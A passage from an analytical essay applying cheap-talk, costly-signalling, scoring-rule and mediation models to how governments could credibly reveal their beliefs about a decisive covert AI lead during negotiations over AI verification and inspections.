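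Talk can therefore still convey a good deal when conflicts of interest are small, but these are best cases. Sobel points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker, knowing this, says nothing meaningful. This can happen even when the two want exactly the same thing.

Exaggeration also doesn't raise the standard on average. In every row of the table, the average standard across all values of p is 0.50, the same as if the listener knew the speaker's true belief. The speaker only loses accuracy. At b = 0.1, a state in this position loses about 0.041 on average, but would lose only 0.010 if it could commit to telling the truth.

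The results are reversed for a state that wants a laxer standard. The cut-points are 0.53 and 0.87 at b = 0.05, there is one at 0.70 at b = 0.1, and from 0.25 onwards the state's statements again convey nothing. Alarming statements are now the more precise ones. At b = 0.05, the listener can conclude that the state's p is above 0.87 if it admits that a covert lead would probably be decisive, but learns only that its p is below 0.53 if it says there is little to worry about. Assuming that Beijing wanted loose limits on AI, its dismissal of runaway AI in Geneva should have told the Americans very little, whereas an expression of alarm would have told them a lot.

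The model also assumes that the speaker already knows its p. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) has the speaker pay to learn, and finds that it then shares everything it has learned. This result is less encouraging for AI because governments pay to test AI models mainly for their own purposes, such as deciding whether to race or how to defend their networks, so they will learn plenty that they don't want to share.

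### When the listener doesn't know the motive

A state may have reason to understate or overstate its p, so a listener may not know which way to correct what it hears. Surprisingly, this can make talk more informative.

Suppose the speaker wants a standard either 0.25 above or 0.25 below the listener's ideal, and the listener considers the two equally likely. The speaker could convey nothing if the listener knew which it wanted, but when the listener doesn't know, two different statements can still convey information. A speaker that wants stricter inspections calls a decisive lead likely whenever its p is above 0.25, while one that wants laxer inspections does so only when its p is above 0.75. The listener sets a standard of 0.69 after "likely" and 0.31 after "unlikely", which reduces its typical error from 0.29 to 0.22.

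Deception benefits the speaker when the listener doesn't know the speaker's motive. A state that wants strict inspections then gets an average standard of 0.59, and one that wants lax inspections gets 0.41. Both would get 0.50 if the listener knew their motives. A state that intends to mislead its rival about p should therefore hide its motive too.

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, studied an informed adviser with a hidden bias and found that in many scenarios both sides do better if the adviser doesn't have to disclose that bias. If that applies to states, a government that exposes its rival's motives may protect itself from manipulation but learn less about what its rival believes.

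Documents don't completely solve the problem either. Sobel explains that a speaker who can prove its claims ends up revealing everything if the listener knows which way the speaker wants to push it, because the listener assumes the worst about whatever is left out. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, shows that this fails when the direction of the bias is uncertain. Some speakers can then get exactly the outcome they want by choosing which true facts to disclose, and most of the others can partially manipulate the decision. A government could publish some of its test results, all of them genuine, and its rival wouldn't know whether the missing ones were more or less alarming.

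Some experimental evidence suggests that people discount biased advice roughly as the theory predicts. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two actions, both of which would benefit the expert, and the listener could also choose neither. When the expert was known to favour one action, listeners partly discounted a recommendation for it and more often chose neither. In a negotiation, choosing neither would mean walking away, so a state that obviously wants something from the inspections may lose the agreement, although a government that doubts its rival has much more at stake than a shopper who doubts a salesman.

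### When the legislature and the rival both hear

A government that wants money for AI may tell its legislature that AI is decisive, while telling its rival that AI is nothing special so that the rival will accept light inspections. If the legislature and the rival can hear both statements, they will notice the contradiction.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed when speaking in public makes a speaker honest. Suppose the government knows whether a covert lead in AI would be decisive. If the legislature believes it would be, it will fund a large AI program, and if the rival believes it, the rival will insist on strict inspections. The government wants the money and light inspections whatever the truth is, so neither audience can learn anything from what the government tells it in private. A single public statement forces the government to choose between the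 money and the light inspections.

Suppose that if a covert lead would be decisive, the money is worth 5 to the government and light inspections are worth 3. If it wouldn't be, the money is worth 2 and light inspections are worth 4. The government prefers the money in the first case and light inspections in the second, so it tells the truth in both. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

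Publicity works only because light inspections are worth less to the government than the budget when a covert lead would be decisive. A government that intends to cheat will value those inspections much more in that case. If they are worth 8 instead of 3, it will publicly deny that AI is decisive whether or not that is true, and neither audience will learn anything. Publicity can therefore keep a government honest if it mainly wants a budget, but not if it is planning a covert program, which is the kind of government inspectors most need to identify.

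Publicity can also destroy honest communication. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if every statement in a treaty negotiation were public, leaders might play to their own publics until only "vacuous posturing" was left. In their model, which has two possible truths, this can happen only if the speaker couldn't have been honest with one of the audiences in private either. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, adds a third possible truth and finds cases in which a speaker can inform the audiences privately but can't say anything credible in public. American and Chinese officials might be able to admit in private that they fear losing control of AI, but be unable to say so credibly at a press conference.

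A government can also avoid the choice by being vague. Suppose the legislature will fund the program if it puts the probability of a decisive lead above 0.3, and the rival will insist on strict inspections only if it puts that probability above 0.6. If both put it at 0.5, the government already has the funding and the light inspections, and it would lose one of them by making a clear statement either way. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to refuse to commit itself in public. The ambiguous term 通用人工智能 in China's Five-Year Plan would suit such a government, though this is no evidence that Beijing chose it for that reason.

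### Aumann and Maschler on acting without giving oneself away

In the 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned research from game theorists including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. They studied repeated contests between two sides, in which one side knows something important and the other can watch what it does. A side that acts on private knowledge gradually reveals it. To keep the knowledge secret, it has to give up some of the benefit of having it.

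Their standard example has two possible states of the world. In an AI setting, suppose government A knows whether a covert lead would be decisive, while government B puts the probability at p. In each round, A works on either large computing clusters or everyday applications, and B watches one or the other. The right choice for A is clusters if a covert lead would be decisive and applications if it wouldn't. A gains 1 and B loses 1 if A makes the right choice while B is watching the other activity. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything.

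If A ignores what it knows, its best plan is to choose at random, working on clusters with probability 1−p. Its average gain per round is then

u(p) = p(1−p),

whichever activity B watches. At p = 0.5 this is 0.25. If A uses its knowledge instead, it makes the right choice every time and has an even chance of escaping B's attention in the first round, which is worth 0.5. But B sees what A chose, works out the truth and watches the right activity from then on, so A gains nothing more. Over ten rounds, using the knowledge brings 0.5 in total and concealing it brings 2.5.

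Aumann and Maschler showed that the shape of u(p) determines how much the informed side should reveal in a long contest. Here u(p) is concave, with its peak at p = 0.5, so complete concealment is best. If A lost 1 wherever it now gains 1, u(p) would be −p(1−p), which is convex, and A should act on everything it knows. It could avoid the loss by always making the other choice, even if B worked out why.

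A state that falsely tells inspectors AI is overrated can't visibly buy every chip on the market without undermining its claim. It has to hold back, which makes the lie less useful. This also makes limited chip buying weaker evidence that a state thinks AI is overrated. China's limits on H200 imports, for example, could also come from a government concealing its belief that AI could give it a decisive lead.

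But the theory assumes that B can see what A does, and B can't see a covert program. If B has only a 10% chance each round of noticing A's choice, acting on the knowledge brings A about 3.3 over ten rounds, compared with 2.5 from concealing it. The two payoffs are equal when B's chance of noticing is about 17%. Stalin could belittle the atomic bomb while building one because foreigners couldn't see most of the work. The weaker the inspections, the easier it is for a state to act on a belief it denies holding. What B can learn from A's conduct therefore depends partly on the detection standard, which the two sides are still negotiating.

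### Assumptions that don't fit AI

These models assume that both sides have the same prior, but governments probably have different priors about takeoff. A listener may therefore hear a truthful p of 0.5 and conclude only that the speaker is bad at forecasting. The listener should still take the statement into account, because a state's temptation to cheat depends on what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct.

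Different priors also make each side too optimistic about persuading the other. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* starts from the principle that nobody can expect new evidence to shift his own belief in a particular direction, and examines how he should expect it to shift somebody else's. Suppose two governments have p = 0.5 and p = 0.05, and a test has a 60% chance of an alarming result if a covert lead would be decisive and a 20% chance if it wouldn't be. The first government expects the test to raise the second's p to 0.07 on average. The second expects it to lower the first's to about 0.43. Both could sincerely propose the test, each expecting it to move the other's belief closer to its own.

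The belief or fact that one side hides also stays fixed in these models, but a government's opinion of AI may change. Finke expects states to revise their assessments of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other policy areas. An honest statement could be out of date by the time inspectors arrive. A government that contradicts itself can also say that it changed its mind, which makes lying safer.

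Aumann and Maschler's example assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. This reasonably describes hiding from inspectors, but not the whole negotiation. If a government discovers that nobody can control its most advanced system, it may badly want its rival to know, because a rival that built the same thing would endanger them both. It could still struggle to convince the rival, which might suspect a trick to make it stop its own work.

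Reputation might make statements more credible if the same states expect to negotiate for decades. Fearon allows for this, but he also describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to fighting but can't rely on the threat of retaliation to keep it, because whichever one is shot in the back will be dead. A decisive AI lead would similarly leave the other side unable to retaliate. A state that thinks a covert program would achieve little has to live with its reputation afterwards, but one that expects to win permanently may not care about being known as a liar. Reputation therefore restrains the states with the highest p the least.

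Even an honest exchange of beliefs might not produce an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations for war to superhuman AI and argues that the inability to make binding promises adds more to the risk of war than private information does. If Beijing knew for certain that Washington put p at 0.5, it would know how much Washington could gain from cheating but would still have no guarantee that Washington wouldn't cheat.

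## Acts that could show what a state believes

Statements about takeoff are unreliable because a lying government can say anything an honest one can. An act is more convincing if a liar would lose more by doing it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces this idea to the economist Michael Spence, who applied it to job applicants in 1973. In Spence's model, education teaches nothing useful, but employers can still infer ability from a degree because able people get one more easily. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that an act can be convincing even if an honest sender loses nothing by it, as long as a dishonest sender would lose a lot by copying it.

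In a verification negotiation, the hidden characteristic is p, the probability a state assigns to a covert AI lead proving decisive. States with different values of p expect different gains from AI, so they should also expect to lose different amounts by giving up part of those gains. Nobody has tried this general theory in AI talks, and the numbers below use the same invented inputs as before.

### Giving up computing to prove scepticism

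A government that says a covert lead would achieve little could back this up by offering to scrap a fifth of its frontier computing, the advanced chips on which it could train the most capable models. Suppose there are no inspectors yet and the cut also removes a fifth of a covert program's value to the government. A sincere sceptic with p = 0.05 values an undetected program at 5.95, so it loses 1.2. A concealed believer with p = 0.5 values one at 50.5, so it loses 10.1. If the other side offers tariff cuts worth 5 to either type of government, the sceptic gains 3.8 overall and the believer loses 5.1. Any reward between 1.2 and 10.1 would make the trade worthwhile only for the sceptic.

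The others learn only roughly what the state believes. A state that scraps a fifth of its computing loses 0.2 × (1 + 99p), which is less than the 5 it gains from the tariff cuts whenever p is below about 0.24. A state with p = 0.2 would accept the offer too, and deterring it afterwards would still take a detection probability of about 0.62. If the others asked for half of the computing in return for the same tariff cuts, only states with p below about 0.09 would accept.

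A bigger problem is that a state claiming to be sceptical usually wants lighter inspections, and these are worth most to a believer. Suppose that the reward for scrapping a fifth is a cut in the detection probability from 0.83 to 0.37. The believer scraps the chips, which leaves it with a covert program worth 40.4, and then cheats:

0.63 × 40.4 − 0.37 × 10 ≈ 22.

The state would have gained nothing by cheating under the stricter inspections. A 0.37 probability of detection would deter it only if it first scrapped about 88% of its computing, and by then the other states would hardly need to know its p.

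Tariff cuts avoid this problem only if the other states don't also relax inspections. If they assume that a state that scraps chips is a sceptic and send it fewer inspectors, a believer will foresee this and scrap chips too. The other states can therefore trust the signal only if they don't use it to make decisions that would help a cheater.

### Slowing down or opening up to prove alarm

A leading state could slow its own AI projects to show that it fears AI, but a slowdown can demonstrate only a fear of losing control. A state that thinks whoever gets ahead will dominate everyone else gives up more by slowing down than a state that thinks AI is overrated. A state that fears losing control gives up little. Under the earlier assumptions about losing control, the decisive prize is worth nothing on average, so a state with p = 0.5 values a covert program at only 0.5, compared with 5.95 for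 the sceptic. A slowdown could therefore come from a government that thinks AI is uncontrollable or from one that thinks it hardly matters, and those two governments would want very different treaties.

A state can better show that it fears a rival's covert program by opening its own sites to inspectors first. Suppose it loses secrets worth 4 by doing so, and the rival then accepts inspections with a detection probability of 0.80. A state with p = 0.5 reduces its expected loss from 10 to 2, for a net gain of 4. A state with p = 0.05 reduces its expected loss only from 1 to 0.2, for a net loss of 3.2. Only the alarmed state would open its sites, unless the other valued the intelligence from inspecting its rival at more than 3.2.

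The rival might also accept the access and offer nothing in return. On these numbers, even the alarmed state should go first only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to reciprocate. Yoder thinks this problem is common because most ways to reassure a rival, such as cutting one's forces, also leave an honest state more exposed. Honest states therefore send weak signals, which dishonest states can copy without giving up much.

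An alarmed state could also prepare for the worst. Bomb shelters, for example, are worth building only if war is reasonably likely. Quek quotes Carl Spaatz, a US Air Force chief of staff, who thought Soviet shelters could be among the best indicators of Moscow's intentions. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received the report just before he wrote a letter proposing a peaceful settlement.

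The AI equivalent would be protection against a rival's decisive system, such as hardened networks and dispersed military command centres. Suppose spending 3 on protection halves the harm. A state with p = 0.5 would cut its expected loss from 10 to 5 and find this worthwhile. A state with p = 0.05 wouldn't buy the protection, because it would save only 0.5, less than the protection costs.

However, a government could have other reasons to buy the same protection. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends that the United States harden its infrastructure, disperse its AI facilities and greatly improve its cybersecurity. But he expects advanced AI to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest. A government that followed his advice might therefore have a very low p.

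### Four kinds of cost

Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997, and Quek extended the list to four by asking when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on its later actions. The AI examples below come from CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
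| Sunk | Now | No | Building large test facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Verifying AI systems and accounting for chips in data centres, year after year |
| Reducible | Now | Partly, depending on what it does later | Investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

(Installment costs are less firm than they look. A state can stop paying for its verification program, so it may also have to tie its hands to convince anyone that it will continue.)

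*Decoding Intentions* (CSET) examines how governments can show what they intend to do with AI, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Both are about intentions, but the requirement that an act burden a liar more than an honest government also applies to beliefs. A government can be penalized for breaking a promise, whereas nothing it does later counts as breaking a belief. Penalties that depend on its later conduct can therefore provide only indirect evidence about p, through what a high p would tempt it to do.

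Tied hands are probably better for showing alarm than scepticism. An alarmed government can tell its voters that it will reject any treaty with a detection probability below 0.80. A government that means this loses nothing by promising it, and neither do people who oppose every treaty, but a government that is bluffing may lose a treaty it wanted. A government claiming to be sceptical would have to promise its rival that it won't build a covert program, and voters may not mind if it breaks that promise. According to Yoder, experiments have found that publics punish broken assurances less than broken threats, or don't punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite one survey experiment with a more encouraging result.

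Test facilities are poor evidence that a government believes in a particular value of p. They show that the government takes AI seriously, but one that planned to race would want them too.

Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the owner forfeits if it breaks its word. They suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment.

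An escrow adds to the penalty for getting caught running a covert program. At a detection probability of 0.37, the concealed believer gains about 28 by cheating, so deterring it would take an escrow of about 76. A sceptic with no plans to cheat would risk little by posting the same escrow, apart from losing it to a false accusation. But once the escrow is large enough to deter the believer, the believer would have little reason not to post it too. Inspectors would then have less to fear from either state, but they still couldn't tell whether a state was a believer or a sceptic.

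Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. He told 1,707 American adults that one country had threatened war over some territory, and that sending the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. This is slight evidence that governments should prefer reducible costs. The participants weren't diplomats, though, and Quek told them what the signal cost. A government that sees a rival scrap chips doesn't know what the chips were worth to the rival, because that depends on the rival's p.

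### Patell and Guest's game

The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint* show formally why a signal with a fixed cost may reveal nothing. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage over State B, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A first decides whether to send a costly signal. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If B doesn't attack, A gets the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V_D to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

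Suppose that c is 10, V_D is 50 and the signal is a sunk cost. A restrained A will accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A will accept up to 60, because it both avoids the war and exploits its advantage. An aggressive A would therefore accept any cost that a restrained A would, so the signal doesn't show which type A is. The same is true of installment costs, since A bears them whether or not it exploits the advantage.

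With tied hands, A incurs the penalty only if it exploits the advantage. If the penalty is at least 50, an aggressive A will send the signal and then leave its advantage unused, so B is safe but hasn't learned whether A is aggressive. B can tell the two types apart only if the penalty is at least 60 and an aggressive A would rather fight immediately than hold an advantage it can't use, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. Reducible costs have much the same effect.

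The result about sunk costs doesn't automatically apply to scrapped computing. In Patell and Guest's game both types lose the same amount, but the believer loses more than eight times as much as the sceptic when each scraps a fifth of its chips. That difference is why the tariff offer can separate them. But when the reward is light inspections, the believer is in the same position as the aggressive A, because it has much more to gain than the honest type and will give up more to get it.

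### When power, beliefs or governments change

A signal sent today has to restrain a state later, when the state is much more powerful and today's large sums may look trivial. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. They suggest that the amount in escrow could grow with the economy, or that a state could deposit things AI wouldn't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. A sufficiently powerful state might take its property back, although the host could destroy it first.

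Giving up a share of computing remains a better test of belief than paying a fixed sum as the value of a decisive lead grows, because the sacrifice grows with it. If a lead were worth 10,000 instead of 100, a sceptic scrapping a fifth of its computing would expect to lose about 100, and a believer about 1,000. But even the sceptic would then need more than 100 in return to accept the deal, which the other side might be unable to offer.

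A state that is catching up has another reason to cooperate for now. Yoder argues that in the early 2000s even a China hostile to the American-led order would have cooperated with it, because cooperation helped China avoid containment and keep growing. American observers knew this, so Chinese cooperation couldn't reassure them much. While it is behind in AI, a country might similarly accept limits on its declared projects, whatever it believes about covert ones.

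The *type shift problem* is that a state's hidden characteristics can change after it has sent the signal. In Patell and Guest's model, B should refrain from attacking only if the probability that a restrained A later turns aggressive is no more than

c / V_B,

where V_B is what B loses if A exploits its advantage. If c is 10 and V_B is 100, a chance of more than 10% is enough to make war the better choice. This assumes that the changed government would want dominance badly enough to accept the penalty for breaking its word. A penalty large enough to deter any aggressive government would deter that one as well.

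A new government can quickly reverse its predecessor's policies. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) is about the importance of clear signals. In December 2023 Owen Daniels, a CSET researcher, published an article on that subject and the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

Beliefs may be even less stable than intentions, because one private test result could change them without anyone leaving office. Suppose that a sincerely sceptical state scraps a fifth of its chips and gets inspections with a detection probability of 0.37. A new model then does something alarming, and the state's p rises from 0.05 to 0.5. A covert program is now worth 40.4 to it, and deterring it would require a detection probability of about 0.80. Unlike a speech, scrapping chips still has an effect after a government changes its mind,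 although the government can buy new ones.

### Hidden computing and other motives

A state can give up only computing it has declared, so a state with hidden sites loses little from the act meant to expose it. If about half the value of the believer's covert program lies in hidden sites, the believer loses only 5 by scrapping a fifth of its declared computing, which is no more than the tariff cuts are worth. If 90% lies in hidden sites, it loses only 1.0, less than the 1.2 the sceptic loses, so the deceiver would accept a smaller reward than the honest state would.

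To judge how much a state sacrificed by scrapping chips, the others need to know how much computing it has hidden. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret AI systems might require fairly intrusive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing across the country. Inspectors were supposed to do much the same job, so scrapping chips can't replace good detection. It would be more informative if large covert programs proved impossible to hide, but then the dispute over p would also matter less.

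A state might also scrap its chips for reasons unrelated to its beliefs about AI, such as their age or a lack of electricity to run them. A government short of advanced chips can present its shortage as restraint, and limits on chip imports can also have several explanations. Yoder describes a similar difficulty with China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, military power, trade routes or national identity. Washington cares much more about some of these motives than others, so Beijing has an incentive to claim the one that will worry Washington least.

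Inaction is even harder to interpret. In February 2026 Mazarr judged that neither the United States nor China seemed to expect a sudden decisive threshold, since neither was taking the destabilizing steps such an expectation might encourage. He may well be right, but he also argues that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. If so, even a government terrified of its rival's progress might hold back, so the lack of attacks is weak evidence about p.

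An act can also reveal more than a government intends. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show restraint by allowing more oversight of its most secret weapons programs or by updating its policy on autonomous weapons. They warn that adversaries might take either step as a sign that new AI weapons were on the way. An act meant to show good intentions would then raise adversaries' estimate of what the US government believes AI can do.

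### What a company's pause says about its government

American AI companies paused some training and held back some models in 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes one of the clearest cases. On 7 April, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The company had concluded that the model's cyber abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and gave selected technology partners access so that they could prepare their defences.

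Anthropic presumably gave up some revenue by limiting access to Mythos, which is reasonable evidence that it took the danger seriously, though the limits may also have helped its reputation. The decision isn't evidence of what the US government believed, because the government gave up nothing. Mythos seems to have alarmed officials in both capitals, but that means the company changed what the governments believed. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments. A company considering a pause weighs lost sales and legal trouble, and may pause without having any opinion about whether a covert program could defeat a nuclear power.

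Foreign governments may not distinguish companies from the state so clearly. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. A Chinese official who thinks this way might interpret a pause at an American laboratory as American policy, even if the White House opposed the pause.

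Chinese state media were more suspicious of the companies' motives when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a China Daily editorial that called the proposal and the support for it "a coordinated play". The editorial said the American companies wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. China Daily had its own reasons to say so, but any of those aims could lead a company to support a slowdown without believing that AI will be decisive.

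Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips away from China made the proposal even weaker evidence. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. If those measures slowed China by as much as the American companies slowed themselves, the companies would keep their lead, so a company that cared only about that lead could have made the same proposal. Slowing down without any conditions on China would have been a greater sacrifice for such a company and more convincing.

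On 14 September, the same day as the China Daily editorial, China released an updated AI safety framework. It said that AI was showing a tendency toward "recursive self-improvement" and that its development might exceed human anticipation and control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. This suggests that the officials behind it take a steep takeoff seriously, but it is only a statement. It would become a costly signal if Beijing used the framework to make Chinese laboratories give up work they wanted to do. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Chinese AI experts have rejected the American calls to slow down and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures. Their refusal doesn't reveal Beijing's p either, since a government could reject a slowdown because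 it wants to win or because it sees nothing to fear.

A company's pause would be stronger evidence of its government's beliefs if the government also made a sacrifice. Washington could stop its own military AI projects for as long as the laboratories paused their work, or pay the laboratories to leave their chips idle. Even then, the pause would be better evidence that Washington feared losing control of AI than that it feared a covert Chinese lead, since a government worried mainly about China would have a strong reason to continue developing AI.

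## Negotiating rules that make misreporting unprofitable

A state acting alone can show what it believes only through actions whose consequences it can accept, and a lying state may be able to accept them too. Negotiators could instead write rules that reduce what a state gains by lying. They could hold both sides to the same standard, fine a government for bad forecasts, let a mediator hear each side in private, or have scientists from both sides run the same tests. Nobody has tried any of these rules in talks on AI limits.

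### One standard for both sides

Suppose a state values each step towards stricter inspections of its rival at 3. If the stricter rule applies only to the rival, the state gains 3 per step by sounding more alarmed than it is. If the rule also applies at home, the state loses 2 per step through delays and lost secrets, so exaggerating gains it only 1. If the state is hiding a program that inspectors might find, the loss at home rises to 6 and each step leaves it 3 worse off. It then has as strong a motive to understate its p as it had to overstate it under the one-sided rule.

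In Crawford and Sobel's model, a state can credibly convey more information when it has less motive to mislead. Suppose each point of net gain raises the standard the state wants by 0.05. Under the one-sided rule, the state wants a standard 0.15 above its listener's ideal and can credibly report only whether p is above or below 0.20. Under the reciprocal rule, the difference is 0.05, the state can credibly place p in one of three ranges, and the listener's typical error about p falls from 0.21 to 0.13.

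The direction in which a state shades its statements would be revealing if others could see it. On these numbers, only a state with a hidden program argues for laxer inspections than its p justifies. But others see only what it asks for, and an honest sceptic also asks for light inspections. Negotiators could ask each state what standard it wants for its rival alone, and then what standard it wants for everybody. A sceptic would ask for little both times. A state that wants 0.80 for its rival and 0.37 for everybody is worried about inspections at home. (This probably works only once, because a state that expects the second question will moderate its answer to the first.)

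There are innocent reasons to worry about inspections at home. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that nuclear negotiators were under pressure to protect commercial secrets, limit disruption and keep national industries competitive. A leading AI developer could easily have a home cost of 4 without breaking any rule. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden program. A state that has one always resists reciprocal inspections, and a quarter of states without one resist too, for the sake of their trade secrets. After seeing a state resist, the rival should put the chance of a hidden program at

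0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.50.

That justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

Reciprocity also does little when inspectors are unlikely to find a cheater's program. The cheater's home cost then falls back towards 2, and it can join the honest states in asking for strict inspections.

The nuclear record is fairly encouraging. Under several treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, told each other the number, types and locations of their treaty-limited weapons and let the other side check on site. They accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Starting small would let AI powers learn how inspections burden them at home while the stakes are still low. But Baker also thought in 2023 that states would tolerate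 a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and has inspectors check that other states are not building them. A leading AI power might prefer a similar arrangement, and its warnings about AI would deserve more suspicion if it proposed one.

### Fining a government for a bad forecast

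A *scoring rule* rewards or penalizes a forecast once the outcome is known. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950, which charges a forecaster the square of the error. Let r be the probability that a state reports, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is S(r−x)², where S is the weight of the score and also the most the state can lose. A state whose true probability is p expects to pay

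p × S(1−r)² + (1−p) × Sr² = S(r−p)² + Sp(1−p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so a state that cares only about the score does best by reporting r = p.

A negotiating state also cares about what its report does to the treaty. Suppose it gains B for each unit by which it raises r. Raising the report slightly brings in B per unit and adds 2S(r−p) per unit to the expected penalty. The state stops where the two are equal:

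r = p + B/(2S).

With B = 2, the state overstates its belief by 0.1 if S is 10, and by 0.5 if S is 2.

A listener who knows B and S can subtract the exaggeration. Without a penalty, a state would respond to this correction by exaggerating more. With this penalty it doesn't, because exaggerating further would increase the penalty by more than the state gained. The correction fails only for states whose reports have reached the top of the scale. At S = 10, every state with p above 0.9 reports certainty. At S = 2, every state with p above 0.5 does, so the listener can't distinguish a state that thinks the chance is about even from one that is certain.

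Often the listener won't know B. Yiling Chen and three co-authors studied this problem in 2011 for prediction markets whose prices influence a decision. If everyone knows that a trader has an outside interest in the decision, the market can in many cases still reveal all the traders' information, because that trader can make a costly trade to earn the others' trust. This trust breaks down when the others don't know whether the trader has an outside interest and that interest would be large. A covert program creates the same problem in a negotiation, because it gives one party a large outside interest that nobody else can confirm.

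It would also make B very large. In the earlier example, a state with p = 0.5 gained about 28 by claiming 0.05, or roughly 62 per unit of belief. Limiting its error to 0.1 would require an S of about 310, three times the value of the decisive prize. Scoring therefore works best when a state has little to gain from misreporting, and reciprocity can reduce that gain. At S = 10, reducing B from 3 to 1 cuts the exaggeration from 0.15 to 0.05. Without reciprocity, S would have to be 30 for the same result.

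The treaty should also score each state separately instead of giving a prize to the better forecaster. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest exaggerate their differences, because a forecaster who agrees with everyone else has to share the prize.

#### Why nobody can settle the main bet

The obvious event to score is a covert lead proving decisive, but no treaty could settle that bet. If it happened, the winner would be strong enough to refuse to pay, and nobody could force it to. The loser might have nothing left to pay with, or no reason to bother. Suppose the treaty can collect penalties only if no decisive advantage appears. The expected penalty is then

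(1−p) × Sr²,

which is smallest at r = 0 whatever the state believes. A state with no outside motive at all would report that a decisive lead was impossible. Deposits paid in advance would help only if the winner couldn't seize them. And if nobody ever runs a covert program, nobody finds out what it would have achieved.

Negotiators can score only forecasts of intermediate indicators, such as whether an AI system will complete a month-long research project without help by the end of next year. These forecasts reveal less about p. Suppose two governments both put the chance of that milestone at 60%. One thinks a covert lead would be decisive with probability 0.8 if the milestone is reached and 0.05 if it isn't, so its p is 0.50. The other puts those probabilities at 0.08 and 0.005, so its p is 0.05. Both get the same score, even though they disagree about how the milestone affects the chance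 that a covert lead would be decisive.

Finke describes a similar trade-off in choosing the conditions for relaxing a treaty's limits on AI. Conditions that are easy to verify generally capture the real danger less accurately. He also expects companies to work hard to meet such a condition regardless of its purpose, while others might try to keep the limits in place after they stop being useful. Governments could game a scored indicator in similar ways. For example, a government that has forecast slow progress can leave its best model untested until the deadline has passed.

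Catching this would require states to evaluate each other's secret models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explained that the states would have to confirm they were testing the right model, protect both sides' secrets and use tests that measured something useful. Secure areas on some AI chips can run only code both parties have approved, without showing either party the other's data. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and they thought the science of evaluation was still at an early stage. Even perfectly secure chips wouldn't help if the government never declared the model.

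### What a mediator can achieve

States may tell a mediator things they wouldn't tell each other. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, asked how much this helps when the mediator can't enforce anything. In their model, two states dispute a prize, and each is either strong or weak but only it knows which. A strong state would rather fight a weak one than split the prize equally, so a weak state is tempted to claim it is strong.

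To put invented numbers into their solution, suppose that the prize is worth 1, that war destroys a fifth of it, and that each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state expects 0.64 from fighting a weak one and 0.40 from fighting another strong one. The mediator hears each side separately and then does the following:

| What the two states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
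| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.64 for the strong state (69% of the time) or an equal split (31%) |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split (43%) or walks away, and war follows (57%) |

A strong state that gets an offer of half doesn't know whether its rival is weak. It can work out that the chance is about 42%, so it expects

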